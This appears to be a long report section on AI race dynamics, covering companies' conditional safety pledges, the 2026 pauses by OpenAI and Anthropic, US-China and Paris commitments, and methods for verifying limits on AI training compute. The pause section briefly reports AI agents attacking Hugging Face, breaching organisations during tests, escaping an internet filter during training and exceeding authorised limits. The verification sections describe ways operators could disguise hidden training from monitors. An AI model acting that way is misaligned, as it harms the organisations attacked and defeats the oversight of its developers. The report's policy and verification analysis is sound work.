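Unlike any of the eight White House commitments, the Seoul commitments asked companies to slow down. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how 20 companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, but by November 2025 eight of them had not, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI).

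The other 12 published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 weighted criteria for managing risk. The scores were low, though the paper acknowledges that this may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. For a rival, the more serious finding is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. Each company also sets its own thresholds under the Seoul pledge, so it could raise a threshold when a model approached it and carry on without breaking the pledge.

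### Safeguards that depend on a rival's conduct

Some frameworks explicitly allow a company to relax its safety requirements if its rivals do less. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework states that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective.

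The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. If another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

That reasoning is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, withholding the same help prevents little. But each reckless company adds its own chance of causing an accident. If a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second company's system with weak safeguards and an independent 5% chance raises the total to 14.5%. That increase of 4.5 percentage points is almost as large as the 5 points the second company would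 add if it had no reckless rival, so for loss of control the clause permits far more than the argument justifies.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

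There is a reasonable case for pledges that depend on what rivals do. A careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, and in Gan's model stopping alone achieves far less than a common rule would. Promises that depend on a rival's behaviour also sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

But a firm in the model also slows down when its rival does. The 2025 OpenAI clause and the 2024 Anthropic clause let a company loosen its safeguards when a rival behaves badly, without obliging it to tighten them when a rival behaves well. Each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met, often without seeing what its rivals are building.

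If every leading company adopted Anthropic's new condition, at most one would have to pause, because only one can have a significant lead. If the top two were level, nobody would have to pause, even though in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader gives up the most safety when the race is close and developers know each other's strength.

As written, these clauses are closer to escape clauses than to reciprocal commitments. The companies may still have adopted them honestly. A company under pressure might well have abandoned an unconditional pledge, and a rival that expected this would have given the pledge little weight. Rivals may learn more about what a company will do from a weaker promise it intends to keep, though such a promise gives them less reason to hold back.

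### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI described its first pause, which it discussed again in *Path to Astra*, a September account of its GPT-6 Astra model. Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Company | What came before the pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
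| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment of its latest models | Two weeks, though its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape past an internet filter during training | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | No fixed end date |

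Accounts differ on what triggered the September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, pointed to an incident on 20 September in which an agent bypassed the filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This condition set no date, and only OpenAI could say when it had been met.

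The August pause also tested OpenAI's own framework. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest danger level, in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework requires safeguards during such a model's development as well as before its release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September with its most powerful hacking abilities restricted. This sequence fits the framework if the new safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI made that judgement itself.

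Some of OpenAI's decisions had a clear commercial cost. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

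No public evidence shows that any developer slowed down in response to another's pause. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's first one, but Anthropic had breaches of its own to deal with. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, yet Mark Zuckerberg implied in the same month as OpenAI's second pause that the industry had no need to slow down. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's broader pause. These releases are weak evidence of whether training slowed, since the companies must have done most of the work earlier.

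That absence doesn't settle whether restraint spreads. The record contains only three pauses, by two companies, within about two months, and each followed an incident at the company that paused. Rivals have no particular reason to copy a pause meant to fix another company's problem. A better test would be a pause by a company with no recent incident, after which a rival changed its training and said when and why. The public record is also limited to pauses that companies chose to announce, so it would miss a company that slowed down quietly and include one that announced a pause while continuing to train elsewhere.

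### Calls for a common brake

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,200. The statement warns that automating AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It says that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, so it asks the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research, including both technology and rules.

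The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and their comments show that they disagreed about how to do it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

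Signing did not commit a company to anything, since employees spoke for themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, saw its value in establishing "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This can matter where trust is the obstacle. A company may privately favour slowing down but still race because it assumes its rivals disagree, and their chief scientists' signatures are some evidence that they don't. The signatures are weaker evidence of what those rivals would do with a lead at stake.

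Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

- *Outside evaluators.* Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- *Coordination among companies.* With help from the United States and other democratic governments, the leading companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- *Cooperation between governments.* Democratic and authoritarian states would seek agreements with each other, beginning with the easiest.

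For the third step, Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be the hardest.

Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. This gave rivals a way to learn more about Anthropic but did not commit the company to slowing down, a promise it had dropped seven months earlier. The two positions are consistent if Amodei believes that restraint works only when others share it. Altman, who matched the promise on evaluators, said that OpenAI could begin addressing safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

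Critics of a slowdown worry most about China. Bessent has argued that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Amodei had already addressed that worry in his September essay, writing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison works best for a limit that both countries accept and can check. If only American companies slow down, the strategic risk depends on how far ahead they are. Bessent himself said in November that China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's models may not be as far behind as its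 chips, but if he is right, a pause of a few weeks would put little at risk.

The suspicion that leading companies want to protect their position applies more to costly compulsory tests than to a limit on the pace of frontier progress. Such a limit would mainly restrain the companies at the frontier, and those behind could use the time to catch up. The effect would depend largely on who drafted the rule, because newcomers could never close the gap if it capped every developer's growth at the same rate.

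The lack of enforcement is the objection that has been answered least convincingly. ABC News lists competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Evaluators inside a company might notice that it had broken a limit, but they could not make it stop. *Pacing the Frontier* implicitly concedes the point by asking for tools that do not yet exist.

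### What governments have promised

Governments have also made promises, which vary in how much they demand. A promise to talk requires little more than attending meetings. A promise to warn a rival about an accident requires admitting a failure that the rival might never have discovered. A promise of restraint requires giving up something the country could have built or used. Most of what the United States and China have agreed on AI so far is to talk, though they also have a plan for warnings.

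After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be the simplest kind of safety spillover, because each side could try the other's methods on its own models.

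The incident channel could be useful even between governments that barely trust each other. When agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI admitted it was responsible five days after the victim disclosed the attack. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal. Had they entered a Chinese government network instead, officials in Beijing might have spent those five days preparing to answer an American attack. A prompt message could prevent that mistake, but a government that really had ordered an attack could send the same message. To be believed, the sender would probably have to provide evidence, such as records of what the agents had done.

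Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human should always take part in decisions to launch major military operations. This comes closest to restraint, though it limits how armies use AI and leaves development alone. It also rests largely on his word:

- No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
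- China's foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).
- Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. They have not said whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to approve each strike.

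In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden reached an understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new version covers many more decisions, so it is more ambitious but also harder to check.

Trump announced a second result the next day, saying that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details on their contents or when negotiations would start (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). When a reporter in Shenzhen asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. During the same trip, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

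Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the two governments might start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build "more mutual trust" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Keeping promises on farm trade may improve relations generally, but it is little evidence of whether a country would hide an AI training run.

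Companies and governments both signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI appear on both lists, but the Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on Canada's.

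Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Those that did not sign matter more for the race than those that did, because a developer that signed still faced its most important rivals outside the agreement.

The published texts differ on verification. In Canada's version, the participants agreed on the urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list, but none of the three texts creates a body to carry it out.

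Most of the declaration concerns warnings and shared information. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and to build a public collection of testing methods, which developers outside the agreement could also use. On accidents, they promised only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits evaluators may not have to change anything.

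The closest the declaration comes to restraint is developers' promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. That would cover the unreleased systems that rivals find hardest to observe. But CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. It also sets no shared limit on risk, so each developer would still decide for itself when to shut a model down.

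## Technical studies of what rivals can check

The Paris call has no inspectors, but researchers have worked out several ways for one country to check another's AI development without learning its secrets. Most of them concern computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. An inspector can count the chips and measure the electricity they use.

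*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the large-scale AI work a country declares matches its description and follows the rules. They must also confirm that the country isn't doing any undeclared large-scale work, either on its declared chips or at a hidden site.

### Following a limit on training

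Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that published proposals set the strict limit anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A well-run Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run at the 10²⁵ limit would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days.

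Each country would begin by declaring its data centres and chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could start checking these declarations immediately by visiting each site, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. New chips are easier to follow than old ones because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

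A chip could also help prove where it is. Servers at known locations send it a message, and it signs the reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this location check among the methods that export officials don't yet use but could build from existing technology. The paper also suggests that export controls would be a good place to test methods for a later AI agreement.

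Next, each operator keeps a register of which jobs ran on which chips. It can hand over a hash of each record, a short string of characters computed from a file, instead of showing anyone its code or data. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, so the operator commits itself to a particular record without revealing it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of whatever goes to the inspector, so the operator could confirm that the inspector receives only hashes. The gateway would also rewrite the parts of each message in which an operator could hide extra information. This would make it hard to send the results of a secret job out over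 the network, but it wouldn't stop the job from running.

Inspectors then re-run some of the declared work. During training, the operator regularly saves the state of the model. A computer that both sides trust starts from one saved state, repeats the declared calculation and checks that it produces the next one. Only the result of the check leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call such trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", because both sides must be sure that it won't leak their models.

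Finally, the inspectors add up the chip-hours they can account for. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 68% of them, too few remain for a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, they would have to account for 97%. A country with many data centres would have to meet the standard for their combined chip-hours, since hidden work at several sites could contribute to one model.

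### What a random sample can catch

Re-running everything would take about as much computing power as the original work, so inspectors would check a sample. As an illustration, suppose they re-run a random 1% of the recorded segments. Each falsified segment has a 99% chance of escaping, so the probability of catching at least one out of n is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Falsified segments | Detection if a re-run always exposes a false record | Detection if it does so half the time |
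|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

Sampling usually catches large violations but misses small ones, which suits a rule about large training runs. The chance of detection also depends on how finely the operator divides its records. If each segment covers 100,000 chip-hours, a forbidden run of 6.9 million chip-hours fills 69 segments, and a 1% sample has a 50% chance of finding at least one. If each segment covers 10,000 chip-hours, the run fills 690 segments and the chance rises to 99.9%, although the inspectors re-run no more work.

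Inspectors can also check a fixed number of records instead of a fixed percentage. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records, however many records there were.

These calculations assume that the operator commits to its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose, and that inspectors can tell a false record from a true one by re-running the computation. Telling them apart is difficult because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a computation. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator might hide something within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. A finding that arrives after the response window has closed also comes too late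 to deter anyone.

This check cannot detect undeclared chips. They produce no records, so inspectors would not find them even if they re-ran every declared segment.

### Measuring electricity

An operator might also run secret work on declared chips and leave it out of the records. Sensors that measure electricity can help detect this because the operator doesn't control them. Two studies from late 2026 tested how well they might work.

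Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering requests with a small language model, and built a monitor that raised an alarm when the current differed from those recordings. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier monitors, built from labelled examples of training, identified it with 97–98% accuracy, but some disguises missing from those examples cut their detection rates, in one case to 43%.

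Kimpson's monitor depends on an untampered recording of the permitted work. If the operator contaminates that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can test the monitor by running training of their own and checking whether the alarm goes off, but this doesn't expose every kind of contamination. Kimpson also didn't test an operator that adjusted its disguise in response to the monitor.

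False alarms would be a problem on a larger scale. If every chip produced one every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would probably look for many chips triggering alarms at the same time, which should happen in a large training run.

A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects training from a rhythm in the building's power use. The rhythm arises because chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. With two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at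 least 87% of the disguised runs.

In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise also took 93–267% more computing power. If this holds at full scale, a model that would normally take 6.9 million chip-hours would take between 13 and 25 million, which would be much harder to fit into the hours inspectors couldn't account for.

The building study used simulated power data, and other kinds of work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. Still, both results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought that work would probably be difficult to identify from power use if a government was trying to hide it.

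### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the hardest part of the problem. They draw on data from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Inspectors could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would still be unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI had identified sites housing only 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites.

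Satellite images work well for detecting large data centres because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one analysis, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of those below.

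By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, so a site just large enough to find could break the rule within a month. If the limit were 10²⁴, 1,000 chips could reach it in the same time, and satellites would probably miss them. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government were trying to, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips couldn't be ruled out.

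Some designers of monitoring equipment leave the problem of hidden data centres to others. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, treats them as out of scope and describes the solutions as "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped". This division of work is reasonable, but a country deciding whether to sign an agreement needs both the monitoring equipment and a way to deal with hidden data centres.

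### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence. They think each could eventually be enough to verify compliance by itself if countries developed it fully, and that together they would cover one another's gaps.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed view of what the chips do | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
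| Taps on the network between chips | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Can work with existing chips | Probably need trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Need little new technology | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Need little new technology | People may lie successfully |
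| National intelligence | A country may be able to do it alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first three layers depend on equipment and the other three on people, so they tend to fail for different reasons. For example, a flaw in a chip's security doesn't stop an engineer from reporting a secret project.

If each layer had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. At a secret site with no taps, sensors or secured chips, only the three human layers would remain, and they would all miss it 12.5% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a government that intimidates its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

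Baker and colleagues based their analysis on existing research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials of the complete system. They expect that operators could bypass the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers could provide some assurance sooner, but nobody knows how much. Monitoring can also leak secrets or concentrate power, so Baker and colleagues suggest limiting it to very large uses of computing power and requiring several parties to approve any action against a violator.

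### Replacing technology with inspectors

Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for immature verification technology, so countries don't have to wait for every device to be ready. For example, inspectors can count chips in person if the chips' location can't yet be verified remotely, or stay in the building to watch the equipment if nobody trusts a remote sensor.

Rivals can also check how the chips are connected. Training across many chips usually requires moving huge amounts of data between them, while answering users' questions requires sending out only short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check these connections without seeing any code.

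A rough calculation shows why this works. A model with a trillion parameters might need to send about 2 terabytes of updates after each training step, which would take about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The same connection could carry hundreds of thousands of words every second. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so inspectors might have to tighten the limit over time.

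If no method gives enough assurance, a country can switch its chips off. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require this, with inspectors or other approved methods confirming that the chips stay off. A shutdown is easy to check, but the country loses all the useful work the chips could have done. Better verification technology reduces that loss by letting permitted work continue.

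Governments may also refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military data centres, where the inspectors could learn about much more than AI. They may be more willing to accept a device that reveals only a hash or a power reading.

### Chips that report on themselves

A more ambitious idea is to build inspection into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would monitor the chip and sign reports about its activity. It could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the chip from joining a large group of other chips without permission.

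A chip's signed report might state how many operations the chip had performed, which code it had run and which other chips it had exchanged data with. A hash could identify the code without revealing it. But the signature proves only that the report came from something that holds the chip's key. Whether the report is true depends on the people who designed and made the device.

Both sides have to trust the device's maker. The country that receives the reports needs to know that the maker hasn't built in a way to falsify them, so the United States would worry about a Chinese device in a Chinese data centre. China would worry about an American device there, because the country that uses the chips needs to know that the maker can't steal its models or shut down the chips.

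Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways around this. The two sides could examine an existing open-source design, or develop a new one together and justify every choice to each other. They could also use two guarantee processors, one from each side, and have the device lock if the outputs disagreed, so that neither maker could falsify a report alone. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors, perhaps by putting one casing inside another, each made by a different side. As an example, Aarne and Petrie say security costs might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which they don't think would make the idea unworkable.

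Inspectors would also need to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random one in 1,000 finished devices. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but only a 0.1% chance if the manufacturer had tampered with just one. Sampling at this rate is enough to discourage a country from hiding a huge training run, which would take thousands of compromised chips, but one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

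Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to avoid this problem. A survey they cite found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their design lets each side observe the parts it doesn't trust, so no processor has to be trusted by both. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also favours equipment that countries could add quickly to existing data centres.

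### How ready the methods are

Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and concluded that the ones an international agreement would need most are often the least mature. Cloud companies already record who uses their chips and for how long, but these records help only if the company is honest. Devices that could withstand a hostile government are mostly still proposals.

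| Method | Readiness | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras and interviews | Usable now | Permission to enter |
| Satellite search for large data centres | Demonstrated | Reliable detection of small or concealed sites |
| Current sensor on a chip | Demonstrated on one chip | Tests with large models and many chips |
| Power meter for a whole building | Simulated | Tests in a real data centre |
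| Proof of which model is running | Prototype promised | A working system |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Proposal | Tests against training that needs little communication |
| Gateway that hashes network traffic | Proposal with a detailed design | A working device |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Proposal | A data centre both sides trust |
| Guarantee processors | Proposal | A working prototype and secure production |

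Privacy-preserving checks are more developed than most. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how several parties can each inspect the code for a check before it runs and confirm that it will reveal only the agreed result. Nobody can guarantee that a human inspector will reveal only that. The process may be much easier for organisations that already cooperate than for hostile governments.

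Researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that current methods could also prove which version of a model a company was running. An auditor could then confirm that customers were using the model it had tested. Companies have their own reasons to want such proof, since it could reveal that an insider had tampered with a model. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype.

Secured chips will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and another 4 years before enough are in use. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, in time for the pause the AI Futures Project proposes for 2035. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, is more optimistic about data centres. It estimates that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI development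 there within a few years, using simpler devices and a shared data centre for confidential checks.

### What remains hard to check

All these methods measure computing power or the work that a country declares, and they reveal much less about algorithms. A better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads, and it can make a limit on computing power obsolete. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁴ in about two years at the slower rate, or in about seven months at the faster one.

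An agreement could also restrict research, but inspectors would have to check what people were thinking about. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. This might work while few people can do frontier research, because a government would struggle to recruit them secretly. It would work much less well if AI systems did the research.

A country that has deleted every copy of a dangerous model also has no good way to prove it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. The difficulty of proving deletion is one reason Barnett would rather stop countries from training such models than try to control their use afterwards.

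Safety work can be only partly checked. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had run an agreed test on a particular model and reported the true result. They might also confirm that it had spent a quarter of its computing power on projects it called safety research. They couldn't easily tell whether the research was good, or whether it was really meant to make the model more capable. In Gan's model, an agreement lasts longer if both countries do the same verified safety research, but they would need to find safety work that inspectors can recognise.

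Intentions are even harder to check. A country that obeys a training limit may have accepted it for good, or may be installing chips in preparation for leaving it. Its data centres could look the same in both cases, so inspectors can only make sure that its rivals would notice early if it abandoned the limit.

### Whether the opportunity is disappearing

Barnett, who works at MIRI, argued in August 2026 that governments may be losing their ability to restrain AI development at all. He lists 15 ways this could happen. For example, chips could spread to too many places, training could become efficient enough to run on small, unmonitored groups of chips, or companies could build a dangerous model that nobody can take back.

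He thinks five of the 15 would be almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. He considers six others difficult to reverse and only four reversible, among them a government's refusal to accept inspections. If he is right, checking may become impossible while a country waits for a better political climate.

The argument is strongest where it distinguishes training a model from using it. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. Once a model is trained, inspectors would have to watch a huge number of small sites instead of a small number of large ones.

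Barnett doesn't show how close any of these developments is to the point of no return. He says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so he recommends acting early. Some of the conditions he wants to preserve still hold. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and only a few companies can make the chips. The 2026 sensor studies also suggest that some kinds of monitoring are improving. His concern applies most to agreements that limit training and need high assurance. Rules based on legal liability or company reports depend less on tracking every chip.

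His recommendations would be useful even to a government that doubts the rest of his argument. He suggests tracking existing chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, funding research on monitoring and requiring developers to report what their models can do. None of these would slow AI development directly. But keeping chip production concentrated is a political choice, since it means denying some countries the equipment to make their own chips.

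### Where rivals could work together

Rivals would trust monitoring equipment more if they had helped design it, but joint research can also help a competitor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas by what could go wrong. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

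- *Verification.* This research mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made, so it usually does little to improve a model. The main dangers are revealing details of one's hardware and letting a rival plant a hidden weakness in the system.
- *Protocols.* These include safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. They mostly write down what everyone already knows, which leaves little to leak, though countries may try to shape a standard to suit their own companies.
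- *Infrastructure.* Shared computers and software can support safety research, but a rival could also use them to build more capable systems or tamper with them.
- *Evaluations.* Tests for dangerous abilities may involve national secrets. Some also need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They don't rank the areas further or compare their benefits. A low-risk area may not be the most useful one. For example, agreeing on a definition of an AI incident is safer than testing whether each other's models can help with biological weapons, but it reveals much less.

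Sharing verification research carries little risk and could benefit both sides. If China learns how to build a better power meter, the United States loses little and may find it easier to check a future agreement. Each side also needs the other to accept its evidence, which is more likely if both have tested the equipment. Methods developed together would also be easier to fit to both countries' data centres.

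Publishing a verification method shows a potential cheat what it has to defeat, but a country has little reason to accept evidence from a device it isn't allowed to examine. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification systems in the open and paying people to find flaws. Either side could still keep a weakness it found secret, so an agreement would be safer if it didn't rely on one device.

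Bessent expects Washington and Beijing to exchange methods for testing advanced models. That would be cooperation on evaluations, one of the two harder areas in the ranking. The governments could reduce the risk by starting with tests for false or biased answers, which don't require either side to reveal what it knows about weapons or cyberattacks.

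## Historical cases: arms control treaties and industry safety bodies

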